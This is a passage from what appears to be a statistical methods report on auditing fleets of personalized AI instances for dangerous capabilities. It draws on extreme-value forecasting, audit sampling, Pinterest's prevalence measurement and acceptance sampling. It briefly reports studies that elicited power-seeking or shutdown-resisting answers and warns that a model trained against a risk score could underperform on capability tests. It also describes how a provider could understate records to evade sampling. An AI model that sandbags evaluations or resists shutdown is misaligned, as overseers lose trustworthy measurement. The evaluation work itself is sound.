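| 0 | 1.7 in 100,000 | 17 | 63 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 140 | 69 | 138 |

The top and bottom estimates differ by a factor of about 27,000, yet the three curves predict fairly similar highest scores for the sample itself. Belzile and Davison give the variance of the estimated ξ as about (1 + ξ)²/*n*, where *n* is the number of scores above the cut-off. With 100 such scores, the standard error is about 0.1, so neighbouring rows are only one standard error apart. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 scores above the cut-off, or 200,000 tests.

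The table overstates the uncertainty somewhat because it holds σ fixed. A fit that overestimates ξ usually underestimates σ, and the two errors partly cancel. With σ adjusted to match, the estimates for ξ one standard error either side of 0 still range from about 1 in 10 million to 9 in 100,000, a factor of more than 700.

Even so, the fitted curve could support passing the fleet when counting cannot. The upper bound from 2,000 clean tests is 0.15%, so the fleet fails if the tolerated share is 0.1%. With σ = 5, the fitted curve would reach 0.1% only if ξ were about 0.33, which is more than three standard errors above zero. The fleet would therefore pass comfortably if the curve still holds at a score of 80, well above any score in the sample.

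### Choosing the cut-off

A high cut-off leaves few scores to fit, while a low one includes ordinary instances whose scores may be of little use for estimating the extremes. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing the cut-off. *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis* describes rules of thumb that keep a fixed number of top observations, as the example does.

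A common check is to fit the curve at several cut-offs and, as *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) explains, look for a point above which the estimates are stable. This works because if the generalized Pareto formula holds above *u*, it also holds above any higher cut-off *v*, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(*v* − *u*). In the example, raising the cut-off from 40 to 50 should give a σ of 4, 5 or 6, depending on ξ. But only about 11 to 16 of the 100 states would be above 50, fewer than the 20 or so that Belzile and Davison consider a practical minimum.

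The test itself also adds noise. If an instance has a true success rate of 45%, its measured rate on 100 problems has a standard deviation of about 5 points, as large as σ. Many of the top 100 instances would then rank there partly by chance, and the curve would reflect noise as much as real differences between instances. With 1,000 problems per instance, the noise falls to about 1.6 points, but the 2,000 tests then take two million attempts.

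### Forecasting rare behaviour in a single model

The best-known use of this theory in AI safety concerns queries to one model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to use a test of a few hundred queries to predict failures among tens of thousands. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds to it with a specified behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one, so these probabilities show how close the model came to failing even when the test found no failures.

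Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which has no upper limit. They assume that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line in the upper tail:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The Gumbel-tail method, named after a distribution of maximum values with this kind of tail, fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it. The forecast for the highest score among *n* queries is the point on the line where the share is 1/*n*. This amounts to assuming that ξ = 0 on the ψ scale, which hides much of the uncertainty. In the worked example, fixing ξ at 0 would leave only the error in σ and shrink the range of one standard error to between 7 and 35 exceeding states, but that precision would come from the assumption rather than the data.

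To test forecasts of misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the actual results. In a second experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that adapt a model to an application) and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

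| What the method forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among misuse queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of misuse queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer among system prompts | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned answer the likelier one | 1.05 | 4.1 |

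For the highest misuse probability, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Forecasts from larger test sets were more accurate, with 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten.

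Most misuse forecasts used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability, for up to 10,000 queries, were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten.

### Replacing queries with instances

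To apply the method to a fleet, an assessor would treat each instance as a query and its success rate on the capability test as the elicitation probability. The highest probability then corresponds to the most capable instance, and the share of queries above a set probability corresponds to *P*. When Jones and colleagues forecast that share for misuse queries, they were off by a factor of about six on average. If a forecast were too low by that factor, it would have to be below about 0.016% for the true share to be under 0.1%.

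Their method of measurement transfers less well to capability testing. Jones and colleagues could read most of their probabilities directly from the model's output, even when these were far below one in a million. But an assessor who gives an instance 100 problems can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, because both will usually produce no successes.

The queries were also more alike than instances would be, because a single model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, whereas real memories come from people with different jobs and aims. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and don't model adversaries who adapt, such as a user who builds up a dangerous memory on purpose.

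The system prompts are the nearest thing to adapted instances, since each turned the same model into a slightly different assistant. But they came from a fixed set of domains and tones, contained no accumulated memory, and affected the model's choices rather than its abilities. The Gumbel-tail method also lost much of its advantage when the researchers combined ten questions into one measure. Its average error was 0.10 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.14 for the log-normal method, and it did slightly worse than the log-normal when they measured errors as plain differences in probability. Capability tests also combine many problems, so this result may be more relevant to them.

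### Later tests and alternatives

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the Gumbel-tail forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. Each prompt was scored by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The method tended to overestimate in the original misuse experiments, but this tendency is therefore not a reliable safety margin.

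They trace the error to three sources. The first is chance in which scores end up in the sample. The second is curvature in the tail, which makes the straight line too high if the true tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. The third is a rare kind of input missing from the sample, which always makes the forecast too low.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail is easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two constructed settings. A provider might try the same with a base model and many memories, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of the risk. A model could learn to do worse on the capability test while remaining just as capable in real use.

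Other work improves the measurements that go into the forecast. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them to match the original. This method estimates harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needs. The paper also uses 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the worst case in the other 70%, with good results. But that is a much shorter extrapolation than from 2,000 instances to a million. The set also consisted of 25 paraphrases each of 309 questions, split at random, so most questions probably appeared in both parts.

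In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) study the related problem of predicting how many tasks a model will solve given many attempts at each. They criticise straight-line fits because the data points are not independent, differ in precision and may follow a straight line only beyond the range of the data. They instead fit a beta-binomial model to the raw success counts and make more attempts at the hardest tasks. The same model could separate real differences between instances from test noise, but its estimate of the upper tail would depend mainly on how well a beta distribution fits the ordinary instances.

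Large samples can make extrapolation unnecessary. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) replays real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and counts how often the model misbehaves. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour at rates down to about 0.003%. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but one was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not match the real environment closely enough. Reaching the 0.003% level in a fleet would take about 100,000 clean capability tests.

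Testers who can generate new inputs can approach a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with artificial prompts, but an assessor cannot generate real users.

### Test ceilings, unusual users and growing memories

If the test is scored as a percentage, the score of 138 in the last row of the worked example is impossible. Rescaling the scores, as Jones and colleagues do, removes the ceiling but also changes the answer. If the tail in the example were exponential on the ψ scale, with about the same average excess over the cut-off, the estimate would be about 2 exceeding states instead of 17. It would be hard to tell which scale is right from a hundred scores between 40 and 70. A ceiling also hides differences between the most capable instances, so an assessor interested in the maximum needs a test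 with problems that even those instances usually fail.

Mixtures of users are a more serious problem for the curve. Suppose 500 of the million states belong to people who have spent months on one hazardous project, and all 500 exceed the threshold. A random sample of 2,000 would contain none of them 37% of the time. The curve would then describe only the ordinary users and predict that about 17 states exceed the threshold, when more than 500 do. The upper bound from counting, 1,500 states, would still be correct because it makes no assumption about the shape of the tail. Fitting separate curves to known groups, such as life-science users, helps only if the unusual users are in the groups where the assessor expects them.

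The tail also changes as memories grow. Suppose that a year later the top 5% of states score above 45 instead of 40, and σ has risen from 5 to 6. With ξ = 0, the estimated number of exceeding states rises from 17 to about 146. A modest general improvement can multiply the number of extreme instances nearly ninefold, and a fit to last year's data would not show the increase.

### Testing every heavy instance

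The assessor could test all 10,000 heavy states in the example fleet instead of the few hundred that Neyman allocation would select. This would leave no sampling error within that stratum, but at 100 problems per state it would take a million attempts.

The chance of finding the most capable instance this way depends on how well adaptation volume predicts capability. With the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the heavy states have about a 55% chance of including the most capable one in the fleet. If the assessor chose the 10,000 states by usage instead, with a correlation of 0.3, the chance would be about 18%. A random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance, so either method is a large improvement, but both could still miss the most capable instance.

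Testing every heavy state does little to tighten the bound on *P*. Even if all of them are clean, keeping the bound at 0.1% takes almost as many clean tests among the other states as a simple random sample of the whole fleet would need. The 10,000 extra tests make sense only if the most capable instances are a concern in their own right.

The highest score among so many tests will also overstate that state's true success rate. If all 10,000 states had a true success rate of 50%, the best score on a 100-problem test would typically be about 69%. The assessor should therefore retest the leading states with new problems and report the second result. For the tenants, it is better to test all the adapters from the start, because there are only 2,000 and a curve fitted to a sample would only estimate what can feasibly be measured.

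Extrapolation is still useful for instances that don't exist yet. After testing all heavy states, the assessor would have 500 scores in the top 5% of that group, enough to reduce the standard error of ξ to about 0.045. Repeating the fit as memories grow could give early warning that some states will soon reach *T*. A forecast close to the threshold is a good reason to test sooner, but the errors in experiments so far are too large to justify passing a fleet because of a low forecast.

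## Sampling in proportion to size, from financial audits to content platforms

An assessor can include many heavily adapted instances without testing all of them by selecting each instance with a probability in proportion to its size. An instance with 180 units of adaptation volume is then 180 times as likely to be sampled as an instance with one. Auditors routinely sample accounts this way, and the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a more elaborate version to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules.

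### How auditors draw single euros

An auditor checking a company's invoices mainly wants to know how much of the recorded money is wrong, not how many invoices are. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor gives every dollar in the ledger the same chance of selection, then examines the whole invoice containing each selected dollar. In an example from HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, a $1,000 item is four times as likely to enter the sample as a $250 item.

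The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), written for auditors of EU-funded programmes, calls sampling in proportion to size probably the most popular sampling method in auditing. US federal auditors also use it, and the Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) includes revised examples of how to document it.

Auditors usually select euros at a fixed interval of *B*/*n*, where *B* is the total recorded amount and *n* is the planned number of draws. The auditor puts the items in random order, adds up their values, and picks a random starting euro within the first interval. The sample consists of the items containing that euro and each euro one interval after the last. An item larger than the interval is certain to be selected, and a very large one would be selected several times, so the auditor examines all such items and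 samples only the rest. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard on audit sampling, auditors should also individually examine any item for which they cannot justify accepting some sampling risk, such as one whose error alone could exceed the tolerable amount.

In the simpler of the European Commission's two versions, the number of draws is

*n* = *B* × *RF* / (*TE* − *AE* × *EF*)

*TE* is the tolerable error, *AE* is the error the auditor expects, and *EF* is a factor that leaves room for expected errors. *RF*, the reliability factor, is 3.0 at 95% confidence, as in the rule of three. With a tolerance of 2% and no expected errors, the auditor needs 150 draws, whatever the size of the ledger. If none of them contains an error, the upper limit on the error is three sampling intervals.

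Many invoices are only partly wrong. Suppose the interval is €200,000 and an invoice for €40,000 is €10,000 too high, an error rate of 25%. The auditor assumes that the whole interval has the same error rate and projects an error of €50,000. At 90% confidence, where the reliability factor is 2.31, a sample with no errors would have an upper limit of €462,000. The partial error raises that limit by the projected €50,000 plus a further allowance of €29,000, to €541,000. If the whole invoice had been wrong, the limit would be €778,000.

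The European Commission's worked example covers 3,852 projects with total spending of €4.2 billion. The auditors expect an error of 0.2%, tolerate 2%, and need 136 draws at 90% confidence. The 24 projects larger than the sampling interval of €30.9 million account for a third of the spending. The projected error is 0.98%, below the 2% tolerance, but its upper limit is 3.0%, so the audit is inconclusive. The main reason is that the auditors found nearly five times the error they expected. The Commission warns that auditors may be tempted to enter unrealistically low expected errors, because this makes the sample smaller.

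### From euros to adaptation volume

The same procedure works on a fleet if adaptation volume replaces money. The example fleet's personal memory states hold 4.5 million units in total, so 3,000 draws give an interval of 1,500 units. No state is that large, so none is certain to enter the sample.

| Group | Volume per state | Chance of selection | Expected tests | States that could hold 0.1% of all volume |
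|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 0.07% | 600 | 4,500 |
| Medium | 20 | 1.3% | 1,200 | 225 |
| Heavy | 180 | 12% | 1,200 | 25 |

If no tested state exceeds the capability threshold, the upper bound is three intervals, or 4,500 units, which is 0.1% of the volume. But those units could belong to 4,500 average light states, which would be 0.45% of all personal instances, more than four times the tolerated share. If the exceeding states were smaller than average, there could be even more of them, and a state with nothing stored cannot be selected. According to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, monetary unit sampling leads to a conclusion in monetary amounts. For a fleet, the equivalent conclusion is about volume, and an assessor should not report it as a share of instances.

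A simple random sample has the opposite weakness. With 3,000 clean tests, its upper bound is 0.1% for the share of instances but about 4% for the share of volume, because it contains so few heavy states.

A fleet can be within tolerance on one measure and exceed it on the other. Under the exceeding shares assumed earlier for the Neyman split (0.01% of light states, 0.1% of medium and 3% of heavy), 0.048% of instances exceed, which is within the tolerance. These instances account for 1.24% of the volume, more than twelve times a tolerance of 0.1%. A volume-weighted sample of 3,000 would contain about 37 exceeding states, compared with between one and two in a simple random sample of the same size. But its estimate of the exceeding share of instances would have a variance only 10% lower, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the light states.

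An assessor who needs both bounds can give each state a size equal to its own volume plus the fleet's average of 4.5 units. Half of the total selection probability is then divided by volume and half equally among the states. With 6,000 clean tests, this design keeps both bounds just below 0.1%. Sampling by volume alone would take 13,500 clean tests to bound the share of instances at that level.

Partial errors rarely have an equivalent here, since an instance either exceeds the threshold or does not. One exceeding state among the 3,000 counts in full and raises the upper bound on the share of volume from such states from 0.1% to 0.16%. Counting a state that scores 55 against a threshold of 60 as partly exceeding would be a mistake, because the result would no longer be a share of volume. Partial errors do make sense for tenants when the assessor samples in proportion to seats, because a tenant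 with a quarter of its seats over the threshold has an error rate of 25%.

Selecting large units with certainty is also more useful for tenants. Take the earlier case of 20 large tenants with 10,000 seats each and 1,980 small ones with about 101 each, and suppose that a tenant's shared adapter alone determines whether its seats exceed. If the assessor draws 150 tenants with equal chances, the sample would miss all 20 large tenants 21% of the time, even if all their adapters, and therefore half of all seats, exceed. If the assessor makes the 150 draws in proportion to seats, the interval is 2,667 seats. Each large tenant has more seats than that, so the assessor tests all 20 and draws 130 small ones. If all are clean, no more than about 1.2% of seats exceed.

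### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views on a given day that went to content violating a particular policy. If item *j* received *C*ⱼ views, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if not, prevalence is

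θ = Σ*C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ*C*ⱼ

This has the same form as *Q*, the share of usage that passes through exceeding instances. Violations are rare, so sampling by views alone would spend most of the labelling budget on harmless pictures. Pinterest therefore also uses a risk score *s*ⱼ from the models that help enforce its rules. The sampling weight is

*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ^ν × (*s*ⱼ^γ + ε)

and the chance that any one draw selects item *j* is *p*ⱼ = *w*ⱼ / Σ*w*. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, Pinterest would sample in proportion to views, much as an auditor samples in proportion to money. In production it sets both exponents to 1, so an item's chance depends on its views multiplied by its score.

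The small constant ε is a floor that keeps an item eligible even if its score is close to zero. The item's chance of selection can still be low. A violating item with a score of 0.001 would come up about 200 times less often than an equally popular item with a score of 0.2. New content may have no score yet, so Pinterest gives it a typical one, such as the day's median.

Sampling riskier items more often would exaggerate prevalence without a correction. Pinterest uses the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, which divides each result by the item's selection probability:

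θ̂ = Σ(*C*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) / Σ(*C*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ), summed over the *m* draws

An item that is ten times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular one counts for a tenth as much each time it is drawn. The score therefore affects the precision of the estimate but not the quantity being estimated. A fleet assessor could use the same formula and a single sample to estimate both *Q*, with *C*ᵢ as usage, and *P*, with *C*ᵢ = 1.

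The price of unequal weights is a smaller effective sample size. With *a*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, Kish's formula gives

effective sample size = (Σ*a*ᵢ)² / Σ*a*ᵢ²

If Pinterest sampled by views alone, all the *a*ᵢ would be equal and the effective size would be *m*. When an assessor uses the example fleet's 3,000 volume-weighted draws to estimate the share of instances, the effective size is only about 740. An exceeding light state adds 0.15 percentage points to the estimate, and an exceeding heavy state adds 1/180 as much.

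Dobi and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% violated the policy. With 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. They recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

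They also simulated a risk score that had become less accurate. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average, but its interval widened by up to 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem. Pinterest also monitors the number of violations in the sample.

### Label error and what Pinterest keeps confidential

A language model that processes both images and text labels the sampled items. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of the daily sample. They draw it with the same selection probabilities, because a model that makes more mistakes on popular content would look more accurate than it is on a set chosen for convenience.

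When few items violate policy, as when few instances in a fleet exceed the threshold, false positives distort measured prevalence more than misses do. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that is a false positive rate of 0.01%. To show that the rate is lower, an assessor would need to test about 30,000 known non-violating items without a false positive. When measured prevalence rises unexpectedly, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

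Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score raised the violating share of the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a weekly change in prevalence equal to 5% to 6.5% of the average level. However, it keeps the prevalence levels and its models' accuracy on each policy confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether false positives are small compared with the reported prevalence, or whether any of these violations are as rare as one in a thousand. Others can use the published simulations to check the statistical method, but not Pinterest's results.

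The system also does not measure how many users saw a violation. A thousand violating views could come from a thousand people or from one. Dobi and colleagues call this measure user reach and leave it to future work. User reach differs from prevalence much as the exceeding share of instances differs from the exceeding share of volume.

A fleet assessor could use the same weights and estimator, with a topic classifier's output as the risk score. The sample would have to be smaller, because labelling one picture takes a model response of at most 100 tokens, while a capability test may involve 100 long problems per instance. The assessor also could not use the same confidence intervals, because Pinterest's variance formula, like clustered standard errors, gives zero for a clean sample. The assessor would instead need a bound based on counting, and weighting by risk makes that bound looser, for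 the same reason that oversampling flagged states did.

### Which size to use

According to the European Commission, monetary unit sampling needs fewer draws than equal-chance sampling when recorded values vary widely and larger items tend to contain larger errors. Adaptation volume varies widely enough to meet the first condition, but it is much less certain that larger memories are more dangerous. An invoice for €100 cannot be overstated by more than €100, so an auditor who rarely examines small invoices risks only a small loss on each. A memory's size does not similarly limit the capability it can add, because a half-page note with the missing step of a laboratory procedure could lift an instance above the threshold.

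The exceeding share of volume therefore doesn't measure risk directly the way misstated money does. Usage comes closer, so an assessor who cares about exposure should sample by usage. An assessor who wants to estimate the share of instances that exceed should mostly give every instance an equal chance of selection. Volume is better for finding exceeding instances than for reporting the final verdict.

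If the assessor does use volume, the choice of unit matters. The number of tokens in memory is easy to record. Counting only the entries on the tested subject would probably predict capability better, but someone has to classify them. For adapters, the natural unit is the number of training examples, but the multilingual experiment described earlier produced very different adapters from the same number of examples. Training examples and memory entries have no common scale, which is another reason to sample tenants and personal states separately.

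If an assessor suspects that volume matters but doubts that its effect is proportional, a weaker weight is a reasonable compromise, set in Pinterest's formula by choosing ν below 1. With ν = 0.5 and no risk score, 3,000 draws from the example fleet would include about 1,880 light, 840 medium and 280 heavy states, fairly close to the Neyman split. A clean sample would then bound the share of instances at about 0.14% instead of 0.45%.

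A poor predictor of capability makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as Pinterest's simulation with a less accurate score shows. This holds only if the assessor knows every selection probability and none is zero.

### Understated accounts

Incorrect size records are a more serious problem than weak predictors. Monetary unit sampling is good at finding overstated accounts because an inflated value raises an account's chance of selection. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), the British standard on audit sampling, gives the potential for overstatement as the reason to direct more effort to large items. But an understated account is less likely to be selected than its true value warrants, and, as the PCAOB points out, an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

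Suppose 100 heavy states in the example fleet exceed the threshold, but the provider's records list each with one unit instead of 180. If the records were correct, 3,000 volume-weighted draws would almost certainly include several of these states, but with the false records the sample misses all 100 about 94% of the time. The assessor would then report that at most 0.1% of the volume is in states that exceed the threshold, although these 100 alone hold 0.4%. The combined design, which adds the average volume to every state's size and draws 6,000, still misses all of them 69% of the time.

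Such errors can be accidental. A provider might record the size of a memory but leave out an attached archive, or consolidate 180 units of notes into 20 units that preserve every useful procedure. The consolidated state's chance of selection would fall from 12% to 1.3%. A provider that wanted to pass could run the consolidation just before the draw. It could also add meaningless text to light states. Doubling the fleet's total volume this way would halve every heavy state's chance of selection.

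Users can also manipulate volume, for example by splitting a large project across ten accounts. The overall chance that the assessor draws one of them stays the same, but the account drawn would hold only a tenth of the project and might fall below the threshold.

Understated states rarely enter the sample, so checking the recorded sizes of the sampled states would catch few of them. Auditors look for missing items by sampling from a different source that should include them. For example, they look for unrecorded debts in payments the company made after the end of the accounting period, and for unrecorded sales in shipping documents. GAO requires auditors to document how they checked that the population was complete and valid. In its guidance on analytical procedures, it also treats a company's internal data as more reliable when the accounting staff cannot manipulate them.

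For a fleet, the records of served requests could serve the same purpose as the shipping documents. The provider's system has to load a memory or adapter to use it, so the assessor could draw requests at random, identify the state behind each one, and check that the sampling frame lists that state with the right size. Billing records offer a further check on business customers who pay by the token, since a provider that understated their usage in those records would lose revenue. Neither source would reveal states that nobody has used since their owners built them. To find those, the assessor would have to compare the frame with the storage system.

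## Industrial acceptance sampling and where it fails

An auditor's sample produces an estimate of how much money is wrong, but a factory that receives 20,000 valves has to decide whether to keep the delivery or send it back. Engineers have used published tables for this decision for decades. If an assessor chose the number of instances to test from the most widely used tables, fleets with several times the tolerated share of exceeding instances would often pass, because those tables are based on the quality that should nearly always pass, not the quality that should nearly always fail.

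### How a sampling plan works

A *lot* is a collection of items that an inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. A sampling plan consists of a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*, which the inspector chooses before seeing any results. The inspector draws *n* items at random and accepts the lot if no more than *c* are defective. If a share *p* of a large lot is defective, the chance of acceptance, written P(accept), is the sum in the Clopper–Pearson formula, with *c* in place of *x*. A graph of P(accept) against *p* is the plan's *operating characteristic curve*.

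Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed early acceptance sampling plans at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. *Lot-by-Lot Acceptance Sampling for Attributes*, a textbook chapter, covers two families of their plans. One limits the chance of accepting a single bad lot, and the other limits the average share of defective items accepted over many lots. The US military later issued its own tables as MIL-STD-105, whose edition E is *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (US Department of Defense, 1989). The international standard from ISO (1974) uses the same code letters in its tables. Its successor, ISO 2859-1, is now in its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), which replaces the printed curves with instructions for constructing them.

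To use the military tables, the inspector looks up the lot size. A lot of 10,001 to 35,000 items at general inspection level II, the usual level, has code letter M, which means a sample of 315. The acceptance number depends on the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the highest average share of defective items that counts as satisfactory over a series of lots. With an AQL of 1%, the inspector accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than seven defective items.

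| Defective share of the lot | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.92% | 99% |
| 1.48% | 90% |
| 2.43% | 50% |
| 3.7% | 10% |
| 4.17% | 5% |

These figures come from the military standard, and the formula reproduces them. It gives a lot with exactly 1% defective items a 98.5% chance of acceptance. The remaining 1.5% is the *producer's risk*, the chance that the inspector rejects a satisfactory lot. The *consumer's risk* is the chance that the inspector accepts a lot the buyer would want rejected, which is 10% when 3.7% of its items are defective.

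### Whose risk the plan limits

For lots of more than 500,000 items, the same tables give a sample size of 1,250 and, at an AQL of 0.1%, allow up to three defective items in the sample. An assessor might use this plan for the example fleet's million personal memory states, since the tolerated share there is also 0.1%. The next table compares it with the simplest plan from earlier, which requires 2,995 tests and allows no exceeding instances.

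| True exceeding share | Chance of passing with 1,250 tests, up to 3 exceeding | Chance of passing with 2,995 tests, none exceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 48% | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 13% | practically 0% |

A fleet at the tolerance limit almost always passes the AQL plan but almost always fails the other plan. Even a fleet with 5,300 exceeding states would pass the AQL plan one time in ten.

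AQL plans can be lenient on single lots because the buyer sees many lots. Under the military rules, inspection becomes stricter once two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail. In the valve example, the acceptance number then drops from seven to five until five lots in a row pass. ISO says the purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer. A supplier whose valves were 3.7% defective would have nine lots in ten rejected and would soon have to fix the process. A fleet of adapted instances is more like a single lot, so passing by chance could leave thousands of exceeding instances in use.

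For isolated lots, the Department of Defense recommends choosing a plan by its *limiting quality*, the defective share that should rarely pass, at a consumer's risk of 10% or 5%. The companion standard ISO 2859-2 (ISO, 2020) covers plans of this type. The plan with 2,995 tests is also of this type, with a limiting quality of 0.1% and a consumer's risk of 5%. Its weakness is a high producer's risk, even for fleets well within the tolerance. For dangerous capabilities, wrongly failing a fleet is usually better than wrongly passing it, because a false alarm leads to more testing or unnecessary restrictions, while a false pass leaves the danger in place.

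The Department of Defense also distinguishes critical defects, which are likely to make a product hazardous to the people who use or depend on it, from defects that only make it less useful. An exceeding instance is closer to a critical defect, though the people at risk may be outsiders rather than the user. Under the military standard, an AQL does not give a contractor the right to supply any defective unit. Likewise, a provider whose fleet passes at 0.1% would not be entitled to leave a known exceeding instance unchanged.

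### Assumptions that adapted instances break

A fleet of personalized instances is less uniform than a delivery of valves, and a stricter sampling plan does not change that. Under the military standard, a lot should as far as practicable contain items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions and at about the same time. A million personal memory states share a base model, but each developed from different work. An assessor can still define the lot as every state on one base model and one memory system on a given date, and a random sample then bounds the exceeding share however much the states differ. The differences matter more when the fleet fails, because the failures found in the sample are weaker evidence about particular instances outside it. If several valves from one production run crack, the rest of the run is suspect, but an exceeding instance used by a microbiologist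 is little evidence about one used by a novelist.

ISO 2859-1 also assumes a stable source. It is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and inspectors have to apply it separately to each producer and process. In a fleet, each user is to some extent a separate process, and the provider also changes the memory system. Under the military rules, a supplier can qualify for smaller samples after ten accepted lots in a row if production is steady. A fleet's record of ten clean samples would not justify the same reduction if the provider had just changed how the system consolidates memories.

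AI instances keep changing after inspection, unlike a valve in a warehouse, which stays much the same, so acceptance applies only to the fleet as it stood on the sampling date. Failures in different instances may also be related, which matters if the assessor recruits many instances through one tenant or vendor.

The last assumption is that somebody can withdraw a rejected lot or inspect all of it. In *rectifying inspection*, the inspector checks every item in a rejected lot and replaces the defective ones. If the sample is small compared with the lot, the average defective share after inspection is about

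*p* × P(accept)

In the valve example, the average defect rate after inspection never exceeds about 1.4%, whatever the quality of the incoming lots. It peaks when about 1.8% of the incoming valves are defective, because worse lots fail inspection more often and the inspector then removes their defective valves.

For the example fleet, this guarantee would take 100 million attempts to inspect every personal memory state at 100 problems each. With the error rates used earlier (a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 1%), full inspection would also miss a fifth of the exceeding states and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. Full inspection is realistic for the 2,000 tenants, whose adapters would need 200,000 attempts.

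### Meters that expire unless a sample passes

Household meters are a closer precedent than valves, because they wear in use and may become inaccurate years after they leave the factory. *Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2017), a non-binding guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), offers a procedure for countries without their own rules. The national regulator sets a fixed initial period of validity for each meter, after which the meter normally needs to be rechecked or replaced. A utility can apply for a sampling inspection to keep a group of meters in service longer.

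All meters in a lot must have the same manufacturer, model, production year and accuracy class. Water meters must also have carried water of comparable quality, so their lots depend on use as well as manufacture. The official verification body draws the sample or directly supervises the draw, and every meter must have the same chance of selection. Nobody may repair or adjust the selected meters before the test, and gas, water and heat meters should reach the test bench within a month of removal.

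Inspectors test a sample of 200 meters from a lot of 10,001 to 35,000 electricity, gas or water meters, and the lot passes if at most 10 are faulty. They can instead test in up to two stages of 125 meters each. The lot passes after the first stage if at most five meters are faulty and fails if nine or more are. If six to eight are faulty, the inspectors test the second 125, and the lot passes if at most 12 of the 250 are faulty. The utility cannot switch plans once sampling has started unless the regulator agrees.

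If the lot passes, its validity normally extends by half the initial period. If it fails, the utility must take every meter in the lot out of service before the current period ends, so the inspection has to happen early enough to leave time for the removal.

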